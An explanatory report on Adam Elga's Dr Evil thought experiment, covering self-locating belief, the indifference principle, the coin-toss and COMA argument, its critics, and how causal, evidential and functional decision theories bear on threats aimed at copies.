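# Dr Evil and Threats to Copy the Target: Should an Agent Give In When It May Be the Copy?

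## What is the Dr Evil case?

The Dr Evil case is a thought experiment about a man who learns of a threat against an exact copy of himself and has to work out whether he might be the copy. The philosopher Adam Elga used it in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (*Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, 2004) to ask what a person should believe about who he is when he knows that somebody else is having exactly his experiences. Elga points out that what Dr Evil ought to do depends both on what he ought to believe and on how his beliefs and values should together guide his choice. Epistemology, the theory of knowledge, deals with the first question, and decision theory deals with the second.

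### The message

Dr Evil sits in an impregnable battlestation on the moon and plans to launch a bomb that will destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force (PDF) writes to him that it has just created a duplicate of him, "Dup", and is keeping Dup in a replica of the battlestation inside its "skepticism lab". At every moment Dup's experiences are indistinguishable from Dr Evil's, and both are now reading the message. The PDF controls Dup's surroundings and will treat him well if, within ten minutes, he does what would amount to deactivating the battlestation and surrendering. Otherwise it will torture him. Elga adds that Dr Evil knows the PDF never issues false or misleading messages.

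Each of these details removes an easy way out. The station is impregnable, so the PDF can neither hurt Dr Evil nor disarm him, and can influence him only through his beliefs. He cannot dismiss the message as a bluff, because the PDF never lies. And because the replica is perfect, he cannot find out where he is by flipping switches or inspecting walls during the ten minutes. The message even begins "Dear Sir" and apologises for not using a name, since a letter to "Dr Evil" would have misled one of its two readers.

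He also can't quickly settle the question from memory, since both men remember growing up as a young evil mastermind. In a footnote, Elga assumes that Dr Evil believes in duplication technology but not in technology that fabricates memories from scratch. Dr Evil can therefore be sure that somebody lived through the childhood he remembers, but Elga thinks he may doubt whether he was that person.

The PDF's threat works only if Dr Evil surrenders to avoid a punishment that can fall only on Dup. Dr Evil has the bomb, but he is on the moon, where the PDF can't punish him for refusing. The PDF can punish Dup, who is in the lab, but he has no bomb to give up, so his surrender wouldn't make the Earth any safer.

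Elga gives Dr Evil two lines of reasoning. In one, Dr Evil reflects that he and Dup are in the same subjective state, so he ought to be unsure which of them he is. If he is Dup and does not surrender, the PDF will torture him. His plans are not worth that risk, so he ought to surrender.

The other is a speech that Dr Evil might have made before the message arrived. In it, he says he is sure that he is Dr Evil and that his station is impregnable. He does not care what happens to any duplicates the PDF makes, and if it does make one, he ought to stay certain that he is Dr Evil. The duplicate ought to be just as certain, though he will be wrong. That is bad luck for the duplicate, but he is no worse off than the lab's other deluded inhabitants.

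In both speeches Dr Evil is equally selfish and dislikes torture equally, but the speeches differ about what he should believe. Elga defends the reasoning that ends in surrender. Even someone who agrees with Elga about what Dr Evil should believe needs a premise about what Dr Evil values to conclude that he should surrender. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, accept that he ought to surrender, but only on the assumption that his fear of torture outweighs the thrill of his evil plans.

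### Caring about a copy and fearing to be one

In this report, the original is the person who existed before any copying and who alone controls what the threatener wants. A copy, or duplicate, is a person created in a state that feels exactly like the original's, including the memories.

A threat to copies can move the original because he cares about them. It is then a hostage threat, like a kidnapper's threat to harm a man's daughter. That threat relies on the father's love and works even though he and his daughter both know who is who. Likewise, a man who cared about his copy as he would about a twin brother might give in even if he knew he was the original.

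The threat can also move Dr Evil because he fears that he is one of the copies, even if he has no sympathy for anyone else. Real people might well feel both sympathy and this fear. Elga makes Dr Evil indifferent to the fate of any duplicate, so that only doubt about his own identity can move him.

Dr Evil is selfish in the sense that he wants not to be tortured *himself*, whoever he turns out to be. If he cared only about the safety of the man called Dr Evil, the message would not worry him, because that man is safe on the moon. First-person desires like this are common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) gives the example of two people, one who wants to lead and one who wants to follow. They favour exactly the same states of the world, those in which the would-be leader leads, but they want different things for themselves.

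### Beliefs about who one is

A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). In Elga's example, someone who cannot remember whether the Yankees or the Dodgers won the 1955 World Series may lean towards the Yankees and have a credence of, say, 0.6 that they won.

A self-locating belief is a belief about who, where or when one is, rather than about what the world is like. Azhar and colleagues note that people pick up such beliefs all the time, by glancing at a watch or reading a street sign, and lose them when they find that the watch is broken. The best-known example comes from the philosopher John Perry, who once followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realized that he was that shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and rearranged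 his cart only when he came to believe "I am making a mess."

Perry's sugar example matters mainly for the change in what he did. *Time's Arrow and Self-Locating Probability* (2020) applies the point to Dr Evil, who would have a motive to surrender if he came to believe "I am Dup" and did not want to be tortured, even though he had learned nothing new about the moon, the lab or the bomb. Some philosophers dispute that first-person beliefs have this special role. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, explain such differences in behaviour by what each person is able to do. The PDF's threat depends on the more common view that a first-person doubt can change what someone does.

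Philosophers use centred worlds to assign credences to beliefs of this kind. A possible world is a complete way things could be. A centred world is a possible world with one person and one time marked as "me, now", written as a triple (w, i, t) of world, individual and time. David Lewis imagined two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, while the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws thunderbolts, and neither knows which god he is. Each is unsure which of two centred worlds he is in, and the two differ only in i.

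Dr Evil is in a similar position after reading the message, if it ought to leave him unsure at all. He knows that one man is on the moon and another is in the lab, but not which one he is. Under Elga's indifference principle, situations in the same possible world that feel exactly alike deserve equal credence, so he should give each possibility a credence of 1/2.

### Three kinds of decision theory

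Choosing an action requires a decision rule as well as credences, and decision theorists disagree about which rule is right. A puzzle in Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) illustrates the disagreement. An agent and her perfect psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000. If both defect, each receives $1,000. If only one defects, she receives $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. The twins reason in the same way and know it, but neither can influence the other.

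Causal decision theory tells an agent to choose the act whose effects she judges best. A causal decision theorist defects, because she gets an extra $1,000 by defecting, whatever her twin is doing in the other room.

Evidential decision theory tells an agent to choose the act that she would be most pleased to learn she had chosen. An evidential decision theorist cooperates, because the news that she has cooperated is also news that her twin has cooperated and that she will get the million. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* contrasts efficacy with auspiciousness, since cooperating is a good sign but does not cause the twin to cooperate.

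Policy-level decision theory tells her to choose the rule that would have been best to adopt in advance, and then to follow it. A policy-level theorist cooperates too, because twins who share a rule of cooperating with each other both get a million. Updateless decision theory is one such theory. Yudkowsky and Soares propose another, functional decision theory, in which the agent asks, "Which output of this decision procedure causes the best outcome?" They add that such an agent needs no binding promise beforehand, since she can adopt the best disposition on the spot.

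Evidential and policy-level theorists agree about the twins, so it takes another example to tell them apart. Imagine a world in which smoking is harmless, but a lesion in an artery makes people both love smoking and develop cancer. On the standard reading, an evidential decision theorist abstains, because finding herself smoking would be bad news about the lesion. A functional decision theorist smokes, because no rule about smoking could change who has the lesion. (Yudkowsky and Soares themselves think this problem badly confused, and keep it for its place in the history of the debate.)

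Dr Evil and Dup closely resemble the twins. Their experiences match at every moment, including while they are deciding, so they make the same choice. Neither causally influences the other. A decision theorist therefore has to say whether the man reading the message should consider only what his act causes, or also what it reveals about the other man.

### The stakes and three versions of the threat

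Elga puts no numbers on the case, but three quantities are enough to describe it. Let n be the number of copies under threat. Let g be what the original gains by refusing instead of giving in, and t what a copy loses by refusing instead of giving in. If Dr Evil values his scheme and his freedom at 10 on some scale, and on the same scale torture is 1,000 worse than the good treatment that the PDF promises, then g = 10 and t = 1,000. With giving in as the zero point for everyone, the outcomes are these:

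| Who the chooser is | Gives in | Refuses |
|---|---|---|
| The original | 0 | +g |
| One of the n copies | 0 | −t |

A copy gets none of g because his controls are not connected to a bomb. The table also leaves out anything the chooser might feel about the others, so it suits a selfish man but not someone who cares about his copies.

In Elga's version the copy already exists. The PDF reports a finished deed, n is 1, and the only thing for Dr Evil to doubt is which of the two men he is. (Either side could make more copies, and Elga admits to some discomfort at the contest that might follow.)

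The target may instead be unsure whether there are any copies. Suppose the PDF sometimes bluffs, or truthfully reports that it tossed a coin and built Dup only if the coin landed heads. Dr Evil is then unsure both whether the PDF built a copy, which is an ordinary question about the world, and whether he is that copy. The two questions are linked, because he can be the copy only if there is one.

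In another version, the PDF has made no copies yet and threatens to make them only if Dr Evil refuses. This can frighten a selfish man only if each copy starts in the state of someone who has just read the message, with the choice seemingly still ahead of him. Whoever reads the message could then be the original, choosing for the first time, or a copy who exists only because the original has already refused. If the original gives in, no copies are ever made, so in this version the number of people in Dr Evil's position depends on what Dr Evil does.

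### Ordinary blackmail

People who hear the story tend to call it "blackmail". The word has a narrow sense in criminal law. Berman (2010), in *Blackmail*, starts from the pattern that a conditional threat is generally permissible when the threatened conduct is. The crime is puzzling because a blackmailer often threatens only to do what he may lawfully do. Decision theorists use the word more loosely. As a working description, blackmail is a threat of harm that is conditional on the target's behavior, that aims to change that behavior, and that the threatener would not otherwise carry out.

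An online discussion, *semi open thread blackmail*, gives the example of a car sale in which the contract leaves out the colour. Black paint costs £1 and green paint costs £150, which is more than the price of the car, so the buyer, who much prefers black, did not think to specify it. The seller then commits himself to painting the car green, at a heavy loss, unless the buyer pays another £10. His only reason for choosing green is to pressure the buyer into paying. If green had been the cheap colour, which he was going to use anyway, asking another £10 for black would have been an offer instead of a threat.

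The PDF's message is much like the seller's announcement. The torture is conditional, and the PDF has no evident reason to build and torture Dup except to get a surrender. But the buyer who refuses to pay gets a green car himself, whereas Dr Evil, whose surrender the PDF wants, would suffer nothing if he refused.

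## Should Dr Evil believe he may be the copy?

Elga's case for doubt starts with a story from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, in which a man named O'Leary spends the night locked in the trunk of his car. O'Leary knows that he will wake briefly at 1:00 and again at 2:00, and that the two awakenings will feel exactly alike, because by 2:00 he will have forgotten the first. Elga thinks that when O'Leary wakes at 1:00, he should be unsure whether it is 1:00 or 2:00.

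O'Leary remembers no earlier awakening, but that is no evidence of whether it is 1:00 or 2:00, because he would remember none at either time. Someone might object that he should trust his memory and be confident that it is 1:00. Elga agrees that people should normally trust their memories. If you don't remember anyone tickling you in the last five minutes, you have good reason to believe that nobody did. But if you are sure that tickling makes so little impression on you that you would have forgotten it by now, the missing memory is no evidence either way.

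His view of his own state of mind has changed since 9:00, when he found himself in the trunk. At 9:00 he was confident that his state occurred only once in all of history. At 1:00 he is confident that it occurs twice, and that its memories are misleading on one of those occasions. Dr Evil goes through the same change when he reads the PDF's message.

### The indifference principle

Under Elga's indifference principle, Dr Evil cannot admit some doubt and still be 99% confident that he is on the moon. The principle is "Similar centered worlds deserve equal credence". Two centred worlds are similar if they belong to the same possible world and the people at their centres are in states that feel just the same, including their apparent memories. Dr Evil and O'Leary should therefore each divide their credence evenly.

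The principle applies only to situations within the same possible world, so it doesn't imply that you are probably a brain in a vat. In some other possible world, a machine might feed a brain in a vat exactly your experiences. The brain's situation would feel the same as yours, but the principle wouldn't require you to give the two equal credence. You may think the vat world far-fetched and give it almost no credence. A stronger principle would require equal credence in all situations that feel alike, which Elga calls absurd.

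The principle applies once you believe that the brain is in your own world. Elga borrows a story from Hartry Field about a maintenance man who is dusting brains in vats when he notices that the program feeding them is labelled "maintenance man dusts brains in vats". If he is confident that many of those brains are in exactly his state, then by Elga's principle he should be confident that he is one of them. Elga accepts this conclusion. Ordinary scepticism would require the man to give up his picture of the world, which he may reasonably resist, but here he has to doubt only his own place in it.

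Wolfgang Schwarz (2004), in the blog post *Indifference*, finds the restriction to one world arbitrary. He sees no reason why it should matter more whether two people who feel the same share a world than whether they share a city. Builes (2024), in *Center Indifference and Skepticism*, gives what amounts to an answer. People prefer one theory of the world to another because it is simpler or explains more. Two hypotheses about who one is within a single world agree on every impersonal fact, so it is hard to see how either could be simpler or explain more than the other.

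Schwarz also objects that the restricted principle still lets scepticism in, because a sceptic with enough skill and money could win any argument by building a vat copy of his opponent. In *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) discuss a case that doesn't require anyone to build a copy. Cosmologists take seriously theories on which the universe contains vast numbers of Boltzmann brains, which form by chance, last a moment and have random experiences. If ordinary scientific methods favoured a theory on which most beings with your evidence are such brains, equal credence would leave you either rejecting the theory or believing that you are hallucinating. Dogramaci and colleagues therefore explore a bias towards being someone who is not massively deceived. Such a bias would favour being Dr Evil over being Dup, who is wrong about both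 his past and his surroundings.

Two difficulties with the wording of the indifference principle matter less for Dr Evil, because he has only one copy and it is perfect. Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, imagines a student called Dakota and her 999 duplicates, each in a coloured cell. The colours run round the colour circle so gradually that nobody can tell any cell from the next. If each Dakota gave equal credence to neighbouring cells, the one who sees green would have to think it just as likely that her cell is red. Weatherson suggests counting two situations as similar only if every situation indistinguishable from one is also indistinguishable from the other. He also raises the case of infinitely many copies, where equal credence in each can only be zero, although the credences ought to add up to one. Builes is willing to give up that rule of addition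 for infinite cases, and otherwise would restrict the principle to finite numbers of copies.

### The coin-toss argument

Besides appealing to the principle's plausibility, Elga offers a proof about a man called Al who knows the experimental plan in advance. In the first case, DUPLICATION, researchers copy Al and his surroundings while he sleeps, and the next morning Al and the duplicate wake in states that feel the same. Let *a* be the credence Al should have, on waking, that he is Al. Elga wants to show that *a* is 0.5.

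He does so by adding a coin. In TOSS AND DUPLICATION, the researchers toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads, and then copy Al whatever the result. Since the coin makes no difference to the copying, *a* should be the same in both cases. But Al now has four possibilities to consider when he wakes:

- HA: the coin landed heads and I am Al.
- HD: the coin landed heads and I am the duplicate.
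- TA: the coin landed tails and I am Al.
- TD: the coin landed tails and I am the duplicate.

The proof has three premises:

1. Al's credence in heads should be 0.1.
2. His credence in heads, given that he is Al (HA or TA), should be 0.1.
3. His credence in heads, given HA or TD, should be 0.1.

Elga regards the first two as uncontroversial. Al knew the chance of heads before he went to sleep and has learned nothing about the toss since. The researchers copy him in the same way whether the coin lands heads or tails, so finding out that he is Al would give him no clue to the result.

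The rest is algebra. If HA stands for Al's credence in HA, and likewise for the other three possibilities, then premise 2 means that HA / (HA + TA) = 0.1, and premise 3 means that HA / (HA + TD) = 0.1. The two fractions are equal and have the same numerator, so TA = TD. By premise 1, the two tails possibilities add up to 0.9, so each is 0.45. Substituting 0.45 for TA in premise 2 gives HA = 0.05. The two heads possibilities add up to 0.1, so HD is also 0.05. Al's credence that he is Al is HA + TA = 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.5.

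The argument now depends on premise 3, which Elga supports with another case. In COMA, the researchers toss the coin and copy Al as before, but they wake only Al if the coin lands heads and only the duplicate if it lands tails, and put the other into a coma. Whoever wakes knows at once that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate, which is the information in premise 3. So Al's credence in heads given HA or TD in TOSS AND DUPLICATION should be the same as his credence in heads on waking in COMA.

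Elga thinks Al's credence in heads should be 10%. The night before, Al knew that the chance of heads was 10%, and he has since "neither gained nor lost information relevant to the toss outcome."

Elga offers a version with a delay for readers who doubt that COMA is a fair guide to the earlier case. Al and the duplicate both wake, as in TOSS AND DUPLICATION, and five minutes later the researchers put one of them into a coma according to the toss. Anyone still awake after that has learned "HA or TD" as ordinary new information. Elga then shortens the delay to thirty seconds and finally to nothing, which turns the case into COMA. He sees no point at which shortening the delay should change the right credence.

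Al is unsure only about the coin and his own identity, while Dr Evil is unsure about other things too. Elga's appendix extends the argument to cases like Dr Evil's. Take any two similar centred worlds, A and D, that a person thinks possible. On the supposition that he is in one of those two, his position is just like Al's, so the coin argument gives them equal credence. It follows that he should also give them equal credence without that supposition. The same reasoning works for O'Leary and his two awakenings.

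### Is the argument circular?

The algebra can also be run the other way, starting from *a* and working out the credence that premise 3 is about. By the first two premises the coin has no bearing on who Al is, so HA = 0.1*a* and TD = 0.9(1 − *a*). His credence in heads, given HA or TD, is therefore

0.1*a* / (0.1*a* + 0.9(1 − *a*)).

Some values:

| Credence that one is Al (*a*) | Credence in heads, given HA or TD |
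|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 |

The result is 0.1 only when *a* is 0.5. Someone who is already fairly sure that he is Al should treat waking in COMA as evidence for heads, because Al wakes only after heads. When *a* is 0.9, he should think heads and tails equally likely.

Azhar and colleagues conclude that Elga's argument is circular. In their view, Al does lose relevant information overnight, because he is no longer certain that he is Al. He also gains some, because he now knows that his identity and the coin match perfectly. These changes leave his credence in heads at 10% only if he thinks he is equally likely to be Al or the duplicate, which is what Elga set out to prove. When they replace the 10% in premise 3 with the formula and repeat Elga's proof, they get back whatever value of *a* they started with, so no value leads to a contradiction.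 *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2024) also notes that the laws of probability alone don't imply Elga's principle, so he has to defend it with assumptions about what is plausible.

Azhar and colleagues call the coin argument circular, but they deny only that it compels Al to divide his credence equally. They accept the first two premises and agree that COMA shows what the credence in premise 3 should be. They also think it reasonable for Al to divide his credence equally by default, when he has no reason to think himself more likely to be one man than the other, and they plan to use such a principle in their own work on cosmology.

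Given the first two premises, premise 3 and the equal division imply each other. That alone is not a fault, since the premises of any valid argument guarantee its conclusion. The argument is circular only if nobody could have a reason to believe premise 3 without first accepting the equal division. Elga made a similar point in an email to Azhar and colleagues, suggesting that premise 3 could be assumed without defence if it were appealing in its own right. They agreed that this would remove the circularity, but said that they don't find the premise appealing in that way.

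The known chance of the coin could supply it. Someone who knows the chance of an event should normally match his credence to it, unless he has information that bears on the outcome in some other way. Suppose that Al and the duplicate would each wake with *a* at 0.9. In COMA, whoever wakes is then 50% confident that the coin landed heads, although he knows the chance of heads was only 10%. If the researchers ran COMA a hundred times, about ninety of the hundred people who woke would be duplicates, and all hundred would think heads as likely as tails. Al can foresee this before he goes to sleep. This looks like a mistake about a coin, and recognizing it doesn't require a view about how to divide credence between originals and copies.

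A defender of *a* = 0.9 can reply that it was certain *somebody* would wake but not that *I* would, and I am probably Al. The fact that I woke is then information about the coin, so I may depart from its known chance. Elga's appeal to chance can't refute someone who has independent grounds for thinking he is Al, but it does show that his confidence commits him to disagreeing with the known odds of a coin merely because he woke up.

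Dogramaci and colleagues find a similar problem for the bias they explore. On Monday a person with accurate beliefs lives in a green room, and after her death someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, a deceived person comes into being on Tuesday in a white room lit to look green, and if it lands tails, an undeceived person comes into being that day in a green room. Suppose you think you are ten times likelier to be an undeceived person than a deceived one in the same world. You also treat heads and tails as equally likely if it is Monday, and give equal credence to being each of the two undeceived people in the tails world. The four possibilities then have weights of 1 and 0.1 under heads and 1 and 1 under tails. Heads gets 1.1 / 3.1, or about 35%, before you consider any evidence, even though the coin is fair.

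In *Against Self-Location*, Adlam (2024) attacks a different step. She grants that there is a compelling credence in heads for someone who wakes in COMA, but denies that it shows anything about TOSS AND DUPLICATION. In COMA, the two remaining possibilities, HA and TD, belong to different possible worlds, and a physical process, the toss, settled which is actual. In TOSS AND DUPLICATION, Al is also unsure which of two people he is within one world. No process put him in one body instead of the other, so there are no odds for his credence to match. Adlam concludes that only consistency constrains *a*.

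To hold this view, Adlam has to reject the usual link between what one believes *given* some information and what one should believe on *learning* it. Elga's version with the delay shows how demanding this is. Al wakes with *a* at 0.9 and is still awake after five minutes. By the ordinary rule, his credence in heads should rise to 50%, but the coin's chance would keep it at 10%. Adlam can let him keep both the 0.9 and the 10% because she also thinks that no rule compels anyone to revise such credences in a particular way. The conflict doesn't arise for someone who divides his credence equally, which is a reason to prefer equal division but not the proof that Elga wanted.

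Builes gives another reason for equal credence. In his example, two people in one world have the same evidence and know it, and a torturer will soon come for the second. If one is confident that he is the first, the other is just as confident that he himself is. Each then thinks that he is safe and that the other will be tortured, though they have the same grounds. If they instead divide their credence equally, they agree that each is as likely as the other to be tortured. Adlam replies that such a disagreement shows an error only if there is one rational way to divide the credence, which is the point in dispute. Her reply is fair, but Dr Evil would still have to explain why his confidence deserves more trust than Dup's, and he can point only to his memory.

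### Memories and prior beliefs

Al remembers being Al as a child. If he ought to trust those memories when he wakes in the COMA case, he should conclude that he is Al and that the coin landed heads. Elga imagines him lying awake the night before, worried about the 90% chance of a coma, and announcing with relief in the morning, "I made it!" But the duplicate would announce the same thing, so Al could work out in advance that whoever woke would be sure of heads, however the coin landed.

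Elga also rejects a compromise, which he credits to the philosopher Jim Pryor, that the experiment only partly undermines Al's memories and so leaves his credence in heads slightly above 10%. Even a small rise would matter because, by the formula above, a 15% credence in heads on waking in COMA would require Al to have a credence of about 61% in being Al in TOSS AND DUPLICATION.

Elga thinks Dr Evil should trust his childhood memories as a record of somebody's life, without concluding that the life was his own. Similarly, if you know that you have just received memories from someone else's childhood, including one of holding a one-eyed teddy bear, you should believe that somebody held such a bear, but not that you did. An anonymous referee asked how a Dr Evil who had filled his station with brains in vats could wonder whether he was one of them, since his only reason for believing in the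 brains was that he remembered making them. Elga replied that the memory is good evidence that Dr Evil made the brains, but no evidence that the person remembering it is Dr Evil.

Schwarz proposes a rival principle that gives prior beliefs more weight than Elga's does. He suggests that two possibilities deserve equal credence if they fit equally well with both one's present evidence and one's prior beliefs. O'Leary expected both awakenings, so his prior beliefs don't favour either. But Dr Evil was certain that he was on the moon, and nothing in the message contradicts that. Schwarz concludes that Dr Evil "should be unimpressed" unless he was already a sceptic.

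Schwarz's rule identifies a real difference between the two stories, but it has trouble with COMA. Al went to sleep certain that he was Al. If he keeps that belief, he must wake up certain that the coin landed heads, even though heads had only a 10% chance. It is also unclear whether the rule applies to real prior beliefs or apparent ones. Dup has existed only for a short time and merely seems to remember being certain that he was on the moon. If apparent prior beliefs count, the rule makes Dup as certain as Dr Evil that he is on the moon, though Dup is wrong. If only real ones count, a man has to know whether he is the original before he can apply the rule.

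In *Exploding desks and indistinguishable situations* (2008), Schwarz offers a counterexample to equal credence. An "Experimental Philosophy Front" tells him that his desk will not explode but that his twin brother's will. It sends his brother the same message and gives him a matching office and memories. Schwarz thinks he should remain confident that his own desk is safe, because nothing he has learned suggests that it will explode. He sees no reason why the position of the flower pots in his brother's office should matter to his own desk. A commenter on the post replied that the Front can't be telling both brothers the truth, so neither has reason to think that his desk is the safe one. Schwarz answered that he still has good but inconclusive evidence, since the Front may always have been honest with him and lied only to others.

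Even if Schwarz is right about the desk, Dr Evil has less evidence than the brothers. The Front tells each brother that *his* desk is safe, whereas the letter in the PDF is true for both readers and doesn't identify which of them is reading it. A difference in the flower pots between the two rooms would help Dr Evil only if he knew which arrangement was on the moon and which was in the lab.

### The externalist objection

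The argument so far relies on the assumption that two people whose experiences feel exactly the same have the same evidence. Externalists about evidence deny this. Weatherson cites Timothy Williamson's theory, on which an experience gives a person evidence only if it gives him knowledge. Dr Evil's memories of his childhood are true and come from having lived it, so they may give him knowledge of who he is. Dup's memories can't give him that knowledge, because his belief "I am Dr Evil" is false. If Dr Evil's evidence includes the fact that he is Dr Evil, he has no reason to give any credence to being Dup.

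Weatherson also mentions John Campbell's view that what a person experiences depends on which object is in front of them. Two prisoners looking at duplicate coffee cups in duplicate cells would then have different experiences, and so would two masterminds at duplicate control panels. Elga's principle might still be true, but it would hardly ever apply. Weatherson doesn't think either theory refutes Elga, who presumably rejects both, but he thinks they reduce the number of philosophers the principle could persuade.

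Builes would make the principle neutral by having it compare only situations that are compatible with one's evidence, whatever evidence turns out to be. An externalist can accept that version and still tell the man on the moon to ignore the message. Elga's distinction between two kinds of trust in memory challenges the externalist more, because it raises the question whether Dr Evil still *knows* who he is after reading the message. O'Leary's case suggests that he doesn't. At 1:00 O'Leary is right that there was no earlier awakening, and his memory of the night so far is accurate. Yet it would be strange to say that he knows it is 1:00 when he is aware that he would have the same impression at 2:00. If that awareness deprives O'Leary of knowledge, the PDF's message should also deprive Dr Evil of knowledge of who he is.

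An externalist who insists that Dr Evil's knowledge survives has another difficulty, because the advice differs for the two men. The original should be certain of who he is and refuse, while the copy, who lacks that knowledge, should have doubts and perhaps give in. But the two reason alike and make the same choice, so at least one of them will go against the advice without being able to tell that he has. Even if the externalist is right about which of them has the better evidence, a man who has just read the message can't use that to decide what to do until he knows which of them he is.

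Weatherson's own objection to COMA does not require externalism to be true. Al may not know whether it is true, in which case he doesn't know whether his memories should raise his credence in heads. He also wakes with particular thoughts and sensations that he could not have predicted, and he has no proof that they are as likely to occur to the duplicate as to him. Elga infers that Al should stay at 10% because he has no reason to move from it. Weatherson rejects this inference and holds that no exact credence is warranted.

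## What if there is no exact probability of being the copy?

Weatherson is willing to treat being Dr Evil and being Dup alike, but he denies that this means giving each a credence of 1/2. He thinks Elga has confused two sorts of ignorance.

### Risk and uncertainty

A gambler at a fair roulette wheel has good reason to give each of the 37 slots the same credence. Nobody has a comparable reason to settle on a number for the chance of a nuclear attack on an American city this century. Weatherson, following the economist Frank Knight, calls claims about the wheel risky and claims about the attack uncertain. In 1937 John Maynard Keynes, whom Weatherson also follows, gave the prospect of a European war as an example of uncertainty.

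A claim can be risky even when the matter is already settled. Suppose the gambler looks away as the ball drops. The ball is now either in slot 18 or not, but she still has good reason for a credence of 1/37. Weatherson therefore accepts that we can assign probabilities to a question that already has an answer, such as who is reading the message. But he objects that Dr Evil knows nothing about his situation that resembles the gambler's knowledge of the wheel. Weatherson considers it "a cognitive achievement" to be justified in assigning an exact probability, whereas the indifference principle lets people assign one merely because they have run out of evidence.

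An example in Elga's *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010) weakens this complaint. Hardly anyone has evidence about whether the number of people born in 1984 was even, yet a credence very near 1/2 is clearly right. Elga contrasts this with a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a second tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Nobody could say how likely the next object is to be toothpaste, because there is no obvious symmetry. Dr Evil's question looks more like the one about births, because it involves two men in matching states. Weatherson could still reply that we know that large totals are even about half the time, and that Dr Evil has no such record.

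Some philosophers represent a person's beliefs by a set of probability functions instead of a single one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each have exact opinions. All the members give slot 18 a probability of 1/37, but their probabilities for the nuclear attack might range from 0.1 to 0.7. The person considers one claim more probable than another only if every member does.

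Suppose the members of Dr Evil's committee give credences ranging from 0.2 to 0.8, written [0.2, 0.8], to his being the original. A member who gives 0.2 to his being the original gives 0.8 to his being the copy, and vice versa, so the range for his being the copy is also [0.2, 0.8]. Dr Evil favours neither possibility, but he doesn't give them equal credence in Elga's sense, because most members think one more likely than the other. Weatherson points out that [0.4, 0.6], or even [0, 1], would be just as symmetrical, but doesn't choose between these ranges, although the choice greatly affects what Dr Evil may do.

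### The horse race

Elga's coin-toss argument depends on the COMA case, in which only Al wakes after heads and only his duplicate wakes after tails. Elga holds that whoever wakes should keep his credence in heads at 10%. Weatherson replies with a story about a bet.

Mack bets on the Gold Cup, a race with six horses, by rolling a fair die and backing the horse with that number. His neighbour Jane knows his method but not how the die landed, and she knows nothing about horses. Her credence that the die landed 2 is exactly 1/6, but she has no exact credence that horse 2 won. Then she hears a party start next door and realizes that Mack has won. She now knows that the die landed 2 if and only if horse 2 won, so she must have the same credence in both. A committee member who gave horse 2 a probability of 0.05 lowers the probability that the die landed 2 from 1/6 to 0.05, and one who gave the horse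 0.5 raises it to 0.5. Jane's credence that the die landed 2 is now as imprecise as her credence that horse 2 won.

Weatherson thinks waking affects Al as the party affects Jane. Al learns that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al. If his credence in being Al would have been the interval [0.2, 0.8] had both men woken, the formula from the last section puts his credence in heads anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.31. The original 10% lies inside that range, so Al has no reason to raise or lower his credence, but in Weatherson's view he has no reason to keep it at 10% either.

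Probability theorists call this widening dilation, and some find it suspicious. The philosopher Roger White imagines a claim about which you know nothing. Someone writes the claim on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, putting the true one on the heads side, then hides which side is heads. You see the coin land with the claim facing up. Your credence in heads spreads from 1/2 to [0, 1], and it would have done the same if the denial had faced up. White objects that if you know your credence will widen whatever you see, you should widen it now. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that each committee member, taken alone, updates correctly. The members had different opinions about the claim, so they draw different conclusions about the coin.

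That defence makes dilation respectable, but Al still knows a long-run frequency that Jane doesn't. Over many races, the proportion of Mack's wins in which the die landed 2 depends on how often horse 2 wins, which Jane doesn't know. Over many runs of COMA, one in ten of the people who wake do so after heads, whatever anyone believes about originals and copies. Al can use this figure if he may think of himself as just one of the people who wake. Weatherson's supporters will say that thinking of himself that way already assumes the indifference principle. It is an assumption, but a much more natural one for Al than any comparable assumption about the horses would be for Jane.

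### A thousand rooms and infinitely many Morgans

Some of Weatherson's other objections require more copies than the PDF has made. In one, a thousand Dakotas are in coloured cells, and each cell can look the same as the next even though the first and last look different. This causes trouble for Elga because equality of credence is transitive but indistinguishability is not. Weatherson allows that Elga could redefine similarity or deny that neighbouring cells are truly indistinguishable. The philosopher Delia Graff Fara argued that no two different colours are indistinguishable, but her view is controversial, and Elga would have to defend it as well as his own. Neither change is needed in Dr Evil's case, because he has only one copy and it is perfect.

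In the infinite case, Dr Evil has made infinitely many duplicates of a woman called Morgan and written a serial number in invisible ink on everyone's left leg, starting with 0 for the original. Morgan has equal credence in every number, so her credence in each can only be zero. These credences sum to zero, although she is certain that she has some number. She therefore violates countable additivity, the rule that when an endless list of possibilities exclude one another, the probability that one of them is true equals the sum of their separate probabilities. The statistician Bruno de Finetti thought such cases showed the rule to be wrong.

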